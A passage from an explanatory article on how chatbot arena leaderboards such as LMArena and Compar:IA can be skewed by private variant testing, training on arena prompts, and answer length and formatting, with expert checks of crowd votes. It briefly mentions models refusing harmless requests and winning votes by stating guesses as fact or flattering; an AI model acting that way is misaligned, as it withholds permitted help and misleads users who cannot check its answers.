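| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

The gain grows slowly with the number of entries. Going from 10 to 27 entries adds only about two points when the standard error is 5, whereas stopping the test early more than doubles the gain. A 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of battles instead of 50%. No user would notice that difference, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close.

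Votes cast after the release reduce the effect of this luck. Suppose a developer releases the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants after 5,000 private votes, and luck accounts for 10 points of its score. The new votes contain no such luck on average, because the developer didn't use them to choose the model. If Arena pools the old and new votes, the excess falls to about 5 points after 5,000 new votes and to 1 point after 45,000. If it counts only the new votes, the expected excess disappears immediately.

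Real differences between variants persist when more votes are collected. Suppose the 27 variants differ in how much visitors like them, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and the standard error is still 5. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 13 points (the square root of 12² + 5²), and the best of them will be about 26 points above the average variant. About 4 of these points are luck, and the other 22 reflect a real preference that new visitors with the same tastes will confirm. The extra votes cannot show whether the winning variant explains things better or merely uses a friendlier tone.

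This distinction explains much of the disagreement about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and found that 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. LMArena estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

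Arena's number is a plausible estimate of the gain from luck. By the arithmetic above, the best of 50 equally good entries with 3,000 votes each would gain about 14 points, or somewhat less with ties. For the best of 20 entries to gain 50 points, the measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, which chance alone would produce only if each variant had fewer than 200 votes. If the vote counts were typical, most of the simulated gain must therefore come from real differences between the variants. Arena regards that part as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This argument is reasonable when visitors' preferences are a good guide to quality, but much weaker when a developer has tuned its variants to visitors' habits.

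Outsiders also don't know how much real variants differ, because they do not have the private scores. Meta's 27 entries may have ranged from near copies to models of different sizes. Luck probably explains little of the experimental Maverick's success, because its answers were visibly different from the released model's.

### Two pairs of entries on the live site

Cohere's researchers tested the effect on Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of the company's Aya-Vision-8B model without telling Arena that they were identical. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

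LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped and the gap was ordinary statistical noise. The intervals extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points for each score. With errors that large, two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. But this does not refute Singh and colleagues, because their argument depends on noise. A developer that publishes the score of 1069 and withholds the 1052 moves up four places without improving its model, at least until new votes correct the score.

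They also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists for release after the company's internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Chance alone would produce a gap of 38 points or more in only about 3% of such pairs, so visitors probably preferred one version. This suggests that a developer choosing between two good candidates can gain more from voters' real preference for one than from luck. But even these intervals overlap slightly, and a single pair can't show how large the gain typically is.

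### Who receives the votes and the questions

Private variants also give their developers data, because a developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers had to rely on public data or ask Arena for a sample of up to 20% of their battles.

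Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. The imbalance arose partly because the site showed some models more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with up to 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka.

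LMArena replied that it deliberately showed the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable, and that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The figures differ mainly because the paper's number, which is actually 8.9%, covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

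Appearing more often does not in itself raise a model's expected score, because Arena's calculation gives less weight to pairs of models that are compared often. It does give the developer a more precise score sooner and more questions to study.

Models also leave the site at different rates. Arena officially listed 47 of 243 public models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles. Some models must be in both groups, because the two counts add up to more than 243. They classed about 88% of models with downloadable weights and 89% of fully open-source models as retired, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

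Retiring a model can distort scores if visitors' questions change afterwards. In one of the paper's simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. If both kinds are equally common and D stays on the site, B wins 55% of their battles, which corresponds to a lead of 35 points. If D leaves while visitors are asking only about the first task, their record implies a lead of 382 points. The example is extreme, but the mix of questions on Arena has changed. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

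### Training on Arena's questions

Data from Arena can help developers climb the leaderboard because visitors often ask questions that have been asked before. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. In Cohere's sample of 197,217 single-question conversations, about a fifth of the prompts duplicated others. This repetition weakens one of the founders' main arguments for live voting, that fresh questions prevent developers from preparing for the test.

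To estimate the benefit of such preparation, the researchers trained three copies of a fairly small Cohere model. The copies differed only in the share of their training data that came from Arena, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

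| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%. On the rating scale, that would be about 204 points, much more than anyone could gain by luck from submitting many versions. Because MMLU scores did not improve, Singh and colleagues concluded that Arena data helps a model do well on Arena without making it better in general.

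LMArena rejected the conclusion because ArenaHard is a static test with an AI judge and no human votes, which is its strongest point against the paper. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its results correlate 98.6% with Arena's rankings, but a correlation measured across ordinary models may not hold for models trained on the kind of prompt in the test. GPT-4o may also reward features of the new answers that visitors would care about less. The experiment therefore does not reliably estimate how many points a developer would gain on the live leaderboard.

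The result shows that practising on similar prompts can greatly improve a model's answers to them, at least in GPT-4o's judgement. It is less clear that this amounts to gaming the test, because MMLU measures whether a model picks the right option in an exam, and a model could become a more helpful conversation partner without scoring any higher. A fairer check would have had people judge the three copies on everyday requests collected outside Arena. The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, still includes the 112% figure in its abstract and specifies that it comes from ArenaHard.

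### The rules in 2026

The researchers asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer could test, for example to three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints", with no stated maximum. Arena reports the results to them privately, and they can withdraw a variant before its test is complete. But once testing of a publicly released model begins, neither Arena nor the developer can stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

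Arena has changed how it presents the scores of models first tested privately. In its 2025 reply, it planned to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. That September, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena introduced a broader rule that labels any model tested anonymously before its release "preliminary" until it has enough new votes, though the policy no longer specifies how many.

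The label warns readers that a score may be high by luck, but it does not correct the score, because the policy does not require Arena to discard the earlier votes. Arena has sometimes excluded such votes anyway. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes cast on or after July 1. The changelog gives no reason.

Other changes address some of the complaints about unequal treatment. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. In September 2025, LMArena's published policy still showed models more often if their scores were higher or less certain. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* normally gave public models an equal chance of being shown, with exceptions such as showing new or leading models more often. Developers of unreleased models continue to receive conversation data to help improve those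 models.

Arena's rules now also address the mismatch between tested and released versions that Maverick exposed. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before its model is generally available must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Meta could not have truthfully given that confirmation for the experimental Maverick. But a developer may still test dozens of variants and release the one visitors like best.

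## Style control and the effect of length and formatting

Visitors may prefer one variant of a model because it explains things better, or because it writes longer answers with more headings and bold type. An ordinary rating does not separate these reasons. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) introduced an adjustment meant to do so. The group wanted to explain why its own ranking placed GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude models lower than many users' experience suggested.

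### How the adjustment works

The ordinary Bradley-Terry calculation explains every vote by the strengths of the two models. Style control adds four differences between the answers themselves: their length in tokens and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. With s(A) and s(B) for the strengths of the models, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

D = s(A) − s(B) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

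Each z measures how much more of one feature A's answer has than B's, and each coefficient g measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. If the answers match in all four features, every z is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. Arena estimates the strengths and coefficients together, then ranks the models by strength alone. The adjusted rating therefore estimates how a model would do if its rivals' answers had the same length and formatting as its own.

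LMSYS measures each difference in proportion to the total. For length, it takes

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and rescales the result so that one unit is one standard deviation, roughly the typical size of the difference across battles. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 before rescaling, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

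Suppose the coefficient for length is 0.25, and two equally strong models format their answers the same way. An answer that is one standard deviation longer then has odds of winning of e^0.25, or 1.28 to 1, a win rate of 56%. In rating points, the advantage is 400 × 0.25 / ln 10, or about 43. If a model leads a rival by 30 points but usually writes answers one standard deviation longer, it falls about 13 points behind under style control. LMSYS did not say how large a standard deviation is. If it were a third, the longer answer would be twice as long as the other.

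The formula gives every model its own strength, so a model that always writes long answers and always wins provides little evidence about the effect of length. That effect is estimated mainly from whether a model wins more often when its answer is longer than usual relative to its opponent's. Style control then uses the estimate to adjust for lasting differences in length between models, which assumes that habitually long answers attract votes in the same way as occasional ones.

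### What Arena found in 2024

Length had by far the largest coefficient. The table also shows what happened when LMSYS left length out and adjusted only for formatting.

| Feature | Coefficient, all four features | Worth in rating points | Coefficient without length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

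The coefficient for lists more than triples when the formula omits length. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the list coefficient then also reflects the effect of length. Because each feature's coefficient depends on which others are in the formula, it is risky to conclude from the table that visitors hardly care about lists.

The adjustment changed the order of several well-known models, both overall and on the prompts that Arena classes as hard.

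| Model | Rank overall, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, both smaller versions of stronger models, fell furthest among these, which fits the suspicion that presentation had helped them keep up with larger models. LMSYS also listed Llama-3.1-405B among the models that rose substantially, but in LMSYS's own figures it stayed in the same place overall and rose one place on hard prompts.

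Claude 3 Opus climbed two places overall when LMSYS adjusted for length alone and eight when it adjusted for formatting alone. Evidently, a small coefficient can have a large effect on a model's rank if the model's formatting differs from its rivals' in almost every battle.

### From an option to the default

Style control began as an alternative view of the leaderboard. It was probably the default for ordinary chat by August 2025, when Arena announced in its changelog that the leaderboard for models that search the web would default to rankings without style control. Arena said style affected votes differently there. It publishes rankings both with and without style control for text, images, search and documents, so readers can see how far the adjustment moves a model. Other organizations have also adopted style control. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), for example, includes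 it in the method for the company's own ranking.

In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to control for two other biases, adding a term for each to the formula. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through, and it noticed that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

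Correcting for position is easier to justify than correcting for length. The side of the screen on which an answer appears has nothing to do with its quality, so removing its effect does not remove any merit. A company's model might really be better at continuing a conversation that a related model began, so correcting for that advantage may remove a little merit along with the bias. The overlap between merit and bias is potentially much larger for length.

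### Emojis and a cheerful tone

Style includes more than length and markdown, the notation chatbots use for formatting. In April 2025, the month of the dispute over Llama 4 Maverick, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added the number of emojis and the tone of the answers to Arena's formula. The AI model Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbots' side of each conversation into five tones, from very negative to very positive.

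| Feature | Coefficient with length and formatting | Coefficient without them |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Length still had by far the largest effect, at 0.238. Emojis made almost no difference once the formula included tone. After all the adjustments, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose. Maverick's emojis probably won it few votes by themselves, though they may have contributed to a cheerful tone that won votes.

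The effect looks larger in the raw results, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. These percentages aren't adjusted for length, formatting or the quality of the models that tend to write cheerfully, so they don't measure how many votes a change of tone would win. The instructions to Gemini also described a negative tone as slightly dismissive or mildly critical. An answer that brushes off the question would fit that description and may lose because it is unhelpful.

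Visitors did not always prefer cheerful answers. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some visitors had asked the chatbots to mock them and voted for the one that complied. In those conversations the tone is part of the task, so adjusting for it discounts some of what the visitor asked for.

### 137,000 votes on a French government site

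The most detailed evidence comes from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes on French-language conversations in which the visitor picked a winner. The main formatting analysis used 137,113 votes on 116 models. Zilinskas works for the site.

The researchers measured each answer as it stood when the visitor voted. In the 11% of conversations that continued afterwards, this excluded later text that could not have influenced the vote. They counted bold passages, headers, lists, emojis and code blocks, and also measured length, sentence structure, readability and variety of vocabulary. They calculated variety as the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, a measure that hardly depends on the length of the whole answer.

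The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. For instance, a 19% increase in the odds raises a 50% win rate to 54.3%. All the figures control for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Measured alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
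| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

Most of the formatting figures shrink from left to right because the features overlap. The last column covers only the 127,092 votes for which every measure was available. The smaller sample does not explain the drop, because the figure for bold on those same votes was 20.4% before the researchers added length and language. The figure for lists in the last column is too small to distinguish from zero.

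Zilinskas and colleagues regard bold type and varied vocabulary as the two most stable signs of a winning answer. Readability added little. The vocabulary result held when they used a different measure of variety, left out common function words, or excluded capitalized words as a rough way to remove names. It may still partly reflect the specialist terms that a detailed answer would contain.

This result is not directly comparable with Arena's finding that length matters most and bold hardly at all, because LMSYS used proportional differences and the French study used plain ones. An extra 200 tokens matter much more when the other reply has 100 tokens than when it has 1,000. In the French votes, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds when answers were short, but only 6.3% when they were long. A single coefficient for plain length therefore understates its importance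 in short answers. The sites also differ in their users, language and models, so the contrast does not show that French voters especially like bold type.

### Bold type in longer conversations

When users voted, 88.7% of conversations had only one question and answer. In these, one standard deviation more bold type was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 7.4% in longer conversations. Adjusting for length and language reduced the figure for bold type from 15.8% to 3.1%, while the figure for varied vocabulary fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

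As a possible explanation, Zilinskas and colleagues hypothesize that bold type helps a reader find the main points of an unfamiliar answer, but matters less once the reader has seen how each model handles follow-up questions. They note that visitors choose whether to continue, so those who do may have different questions or habits from those who vote at once. The number of turns also does not show how carefully anyone read.

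The way the researchers counted formatting could also explain some of the drop. They added up the bold passages from all the turns, so the same difference in formatting style produces a larger difference in the count in conversations with more turns, and each bold passage would then appear to matter less. But they also added up length across turns, and its figure fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%, so the counting method is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

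The effect of formatting also varied with the task. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning in programming requests but 6.1% lower odds in writing requests. Bold type was associated with higher odds in explanations, summaries and advice, and with lower odds in translations, though the translation result could be due to chance. The details are uncertain because the researchers sorted the requests with an untested list of keywords, and about a third did not fit any category. Still, the pattern suggests that voters reward formatting where it is useful. A single adjustment for all requests cannot account for this variation.

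### Large changes of rank and no clear gain in accuracy

Adjusting for formatting left the French ratings broadly similar (the old and new ratings had a correlation of 0.985), but many models had ratings so close that their ranks changed considerably. Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 15th, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. The adjustment reversed the expected winner in only 5.3% of the battles. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models at least ten places.

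In July 2026, style control changed the rankings even more on the public Compar:IA leaderboard, which applies it by default. It moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many readers would find the adjusted order more believable, but mainly because they already expect GPT-5.3 to be the better model.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether the adjusted ranking was more accurate by comparing it with seven benchmarks that do not use preference votes. A correlation of 1 would mean that a benchmark and the French site ranked the models in the same order.

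| Benchmark | Models compared | Unadjusted ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (a combined score) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
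| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered agreement with every benchmark. This is some evidence that formatting correlates with ability, because removing its effect should have raised agreement if formatting only distorted the votes. The evidence is weak because the differences are small and none is statistically clear. The seven comparisons also share many models, so they are not independent. The largest comparison left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, whose positions changed most on the public leaderboard.

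Style control doesn't always produce a more plausible order, as two Gemini models in the comparison show. The Epoch index rates Gemini 3.1 Pro well above the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 154.9 against 140.3. But on the public French leaderboard, Flash ranked ten places above Pro before style control and fifteen places above it afterward.

### When the longer answer is better

A long answer may win because it covers the question fully. LMSYS acknowledged this, giving the example of a reasoning problem, where showing each step makes an answer both longer and better. Style control adjusts for length whether it comes from useful steps or padding, so it attributes part of the benefit of good reasoning to length and removes it from the model's rating.

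Refusals may have a similar effect. If one model declines a harmless request in one line and the other answers in full, the refusal is both shorter and less useful. Many such battles would raise the length coefficient even if no visitor cared about length. LMSYS mentioned refusal-related words as a possible feature for a later version, but its published adjustment did not use them.

The French data suggest that this overlap between style and quality is common. A model's average use of bold, lists and headers had a correlation of 0.60 with its unadjusted rating. Strong models may organize their answers better, or heavy formatting may have raised their ratings. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that the votes alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

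The adjustment also corrects only for the kinds of style it includes. Arena's four original features do not measure vocabulary, flattery or how confident an answer sounds. If two answers have the same length and formatting, but one wins votes by stating a guess as a fact, the gain stays in the model's rating. Developers who know which features Arena adjusts for can also try to win votes through style that it does not adjust for. The French result for vocabulary suggests how much of the effect of style may remain, though some of that association may reflect better content.

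Style control may also penalize style features that win no votes. Suppose a developer adds a standard closing paragraph to every answer and visitors ignore it. The model's win rate stays the same, but its answers are longer, so the calculation attributes more of its success to length and lowers its adjusted rating. That may be a reasonable way to discourage padding. A model can also raise its adjusted rating by shortening its answers, as long as it loses fewer votes than the average coefficient predicts.

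### Why it cannot show that voters chose style over correctness

The coefficient for length cannot prove that voters reward long answers over right ones, though critics sometimes treat it as proof, because the formula contains no measure of correctness. The table describes two groups of voters who would produce the same result in 100 battles between equally strong models, where exactly one answer in each battle is right and one is longer by a standard deviation.

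| | Voters who go partly by length and can't tell what is right | Voters who always recognize the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Battles in which the longer answer is right | 50 | 56 |
| Battles that the longer answer wins | 56 | 56 |
| Battles that the right answer wins | 50 | 100 |

In both cases the longer answer wins 56 times, so style control estimates the same coefficient, about 0.24. The adjustment removes a bias when the voters are uninformed, but when they are informed it penalizes models for giving correct answers that happen to be long. Telling the two cases apart requires checking the answers.

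Even when the coefficient does reflect bias, adjusting for it adds no information about which answer is right. In the earlier example with an informed share of 20%, the right answer won only 44% of the votes. If length alone had misled the uninformed voters, perfect style control would in effect turn their votes into random guesses, and the right answer would win 60%. This would put the better model ahead, but four fifths of the votes would still be uninformative. If the wrong answers had won by sounding confident instead, adjusting for length would not correct the result.

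### Changing the style and nothing else

A randomized experiment could help settle whether presentation affects votes. In 2024 LMSYS said it wanted to run randomized trials of length and markdown. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues still considered such an experiment necessary before anyone could claim a causal effect. An arena could show the same answers with formatting to some visitors and without it to others, then compare how often each answer wins. Because visitors would be assigned at random, a difference in the votes could be attributed to the formatting.

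The design would also test the proposed explanation for why the effect of bold type fades. If visitors use formatting mainly to navigate an unfamiliar answer, removing it should change more votes after one question than after several. With visitors' consent, researchers could record scrolling and reading time to see whether bold type guides their attention.

Length is harder to isolate, because adding a sentence usually adds or repeats information. Experimenters could write padding that contains nothing new, but the result would apply only to padding, not to the longer answers that models normally write. Even a clear effect of formatting would need interpretation, since headings may win votes by making a correct answer easier to understand or a wrong one look authoritative. To separate those cases, researchers need answers whose errors they know in advance, such as the deliberately flawed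 ones Wu and Aji made for *Style Over Substance*.

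## Experts check the crowd's votes

Critics argue that visitors who ask a question because they do not know the answer are poor judges of the replies, even if they are honest and attentive.

Voters who don't know the answer beforehand can still judge correctly. They may notice that the two answers contradict each other and look the point up, or ask a follow-up question that exposes a mistake. Their ignorance affects the vote only if they don't check the answer before voting. Even then, uninformed votes favour the worse model only if the voters share a habit that benefits it, such as trusting the more detailed answer.

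Several research groups and one company have had other people judge the same answers again to find out how often voters are wrong.

### Where ignorance matters

A voter's ignorance is harmless for some questions and serious for others.

| Kind of question | Example | Does ignorance matter? |
|---|---|---|
| The voter already knows the answer | A botanist asks for the name of a plant's change between its haploid and diploid forms | No |
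| The voter can check the answer | A request for a program that prints a Christmas tree made of asterisks | Only if they vote without running both programs |
| The answer is a matter of taste | A birthday poem | No |
| The voter neither knows the answer nor can easily check it | A question about an unfamiliar illness | Yes |

The plant and Christmas tree examples come from real battles that LMSYS published in the founders' 2024 paper on Arena. Who asks a question matters as much as the question itself. A botanist who asks about plant forms is testing the models, while a student who pastes the same question from a homework sheet may not know which answer is right.

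Being able to check an answer also helps only if voters do it before they vote. The blogger Goedecke, in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, points out that people trying to fix a program end up using whichever model fixes it, whereas people merely comparing answers are easier to impress. Visitors to Arena can vote before running any code, and the ranking won't reflect what they learn if they run it afterward.

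Answers to requests that look like a matter of taste can also contain factual claims. In another of the published examples, someone asked for things to do with their girlfriend in Lille. Llama-2-70b-chat suggested a tour of the region's wines, including Chablis, which comes from Burgundy, about 300 kilometres to the south. An AI judge rated this answer and GPT-4's as a tie, and LMSYS described the two lists as equally helpful.

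Nobody knows what share of votes falls in the last row of the table. The best available substitute is a breakdown of requests by purpose. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes more than 24,000 conversations from the part of Arena where the models search the web. An AI model sorted the requests and classed only 19.3% as simple factual lookups. The rest were for things such as explanations, recommendations, analysis or creative writing. The share of lookups is probably lower still on the main site, where visitors ask more often for programming help and fiction.

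That figure could understate or overstate the problem. An explanation of how a vaccine works is not a lookup, but it can be wrong, and the person who asked for it is unlikely to notice. Not every lookup causes trouble, though, because many visitors could check the answer with a quick search.

### The founders' check of 160 battles

To check the quality of the votes, LMSYS drew a random sample of battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, read the questions and answers without seeing the models' names. They checked the facts with tools such as search engines, which took three to five minutes per battle, and chose the answer they preferred. The sample was probably 160 battles against each opponent, though the paper's wording could also mean 160 in total. Agreement figures such as 83.1% correspond to a whole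 number of battles out of 160 but not out of 80.

The last column of the table shows the agreement to expect if two judges each chose GPT-4-Turbo as often as they actually did, but regardless of the battle they were judging. This column is not in the paper.

| Judges compared | GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors and expert 1 | Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 75% |
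| Visitors and expert 2 | Llama-2-13B | 77.8% | 73% |
| The two experts | Llama-2-13B | 89.8% | 79% |
| Visitors and expert 1 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 67% |
| Visitors and expert 2 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.1% | 71% |
| The two experts | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79.4% | 76% |

LMSYS considered these agreement rates high and concluded that the votes were of decent quality. It attributed most of the disagreement between the experts to questions without a single right answer. One of its examples was the plant question, where judges' tastes can differ even though the facts are clear. GPT-4-Turbo gave only the correct term and Llama-2-13B gave the same term with an explanation, so a judge could reasonably prefer either.

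Visitors agreed with the experts less often than the experts agreed with each other. LMSYS put this gap at 5 to 10 percentage points and attributed it mostly to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, but the paper gives no count of such errors. The gap averaged about 14 points in the battles against Llama-2-13B and only one point in those against GPT-3.5-Turbo, where the second expert agreed with the visitors more often than with the first expert.

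The agreement rates are also less reassuring than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles whoever judged them. Visitors chose it over Llama-2-13B 81.2% of the time, and the first expert chose it 89.4% of the time. Two people choosing at random at those rates would agree in about 75% of battles, slightly more than the 73% in which the visitors and the expert agreed. This calculation assumes no ties. The paper doesn't explain how it counted ties, and many ties would lower chance agreement, so the votes may have been better than this comparison suggests. Still, agreement on such an uneven match is weak evidence that voters can spot the right answer.

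### How far the lead shrank

In the same battles, both experts gave GPT-4-Turbo a higher win rate against each opponent than the visitors did. LMSYS also had GPT-4 judge the answers.

| Judge | Win rate against Llama-2-13B | Lead in rating points | Win rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo | Lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 81.2% | 254 | 76.3% | 203 |
| Expert 1 | 89.4% | 370 | 82.5% | 269 |
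| Expert 2 | 86.9% | 329 | 89.4% | 370 |
| GPT-4 | 78.8% | 228 | 79.4% | 234 |

The first expert's judgements imply a lead of about 370 points for GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B, compared with 254 from the visitors' votes. The difference amounts to 13 of 160 battles, which is close to what chance could produce, but all four comparisons between an expert and the visitors differ in the same direction.

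A smaller lead in the same order is what random votes would produce. If the expert was always right and uninformed visitors guessed, the visitors' win rate would be

k × 89.4% + (1 − k) × 50% = 81.2%

which makes the informed share, k, about 0.79. The same calculation with the second expert gives 0.85. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the two experts' choices give 0.81 and 0.67. On this reading, between two thirds and six sevenths of the votes came from people who could tell which answer was better.

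The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the others guessed. If uninformed visitors chose GPT-4-Turbo 70% of the time because its answers looked more impressive, k would be only 0.58. Their ignorance would hardly show in the win rate, because the model they favoured for its looks was also the better one. Some sampled questions were also matters of taste, where being informed means little. The range from 0.67 to 0.85 is best understood as what the founders' data imply under favourable assumptions.

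Replacing the crowd with GPT-4 as the judge would not have brought the ranking closer to the experts'. GPT-4-Turbo's lead over Llama-2-13B was smaller in GPT-4's verdicts than in the visitors' votes, and those verdicts matched the votes 75.6% of the time against both opponents.

### Subtler errors in newer models

The founders' test used three models from 2023, two of them clearly weaker than the third. Goedecke argues that models like these are easy to compare. People could see that GPT-4 was stronger than GPT-3.5 because it solved harder problems and got confused less often. He thinks ordinary users can no longer judge the content of answers from models past about the level of GPT-4.

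Goedecke illustrates this with his own visit to Arena, where he asked about the policies of Lord Cornwallis, an eighteenth-century governor of British India. He got two long answers that broadly agreed but stressed different motives. One emphasized the creation of a class of Indian landowners loyal to the British, the other the exclusion of Indians from influence over the administration. Goedecke could not tell which was better, and if one had contained a false claim, he would have had no obvious way to notice. His example does not prove that a wrong answer would have won, since a historian might also have found both acceptable.

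As models get stronger, correctness also decides fewer battles. Suppose two models are equally right or equally wrong in 90% of battles, while only model A is right in 6% and only model B is right in 4%. The table shows A's overall win rate, first when visitors have no other preference, and then when they slightly prefer B's style and give B 51% of the battles in which correctness doesn't differ.

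| Voters | No preference for style | Slight preference for B's style |
|---|---|---|
| All recognize the right answer | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 20% recognize it and the rest guess | 50.2% | 49.3% |

When voters are informed, A stays ahead in both cases. When only 20% of voters are informed, a barely noticeable preference for B's style is enough to put B first, even though it is less accurate. Even unbiased guessing can therefore do harm, because it weakens the effect of correctness but not the effect of style.

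Some evidence suggests that voters did not become worse at comparing the same models over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. If voters had become less able to tell the answers apart, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner would have drifted towards one half. That share did not move in 2024, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about two percentage points between January and August.

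Visitors did reject both answers more often. Among 14 pairs of models that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Chen and colleagues found the same trend among individual voters over time, and it persisted when they allowed for differences in the prompts. They conclude that better models had raised people's standards, made them look more closely, or both. Visitors who clicked without reading would probably not show such a steady change.

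These results can't settle Goedecke's point, because they come from judging old models again, not new models with subtler errors. They also don't rule out a constant bias. If visitors had always overrated one model in a pair for its confident tone, its share of the votes would still have stayed flat.

### Code that voters can run

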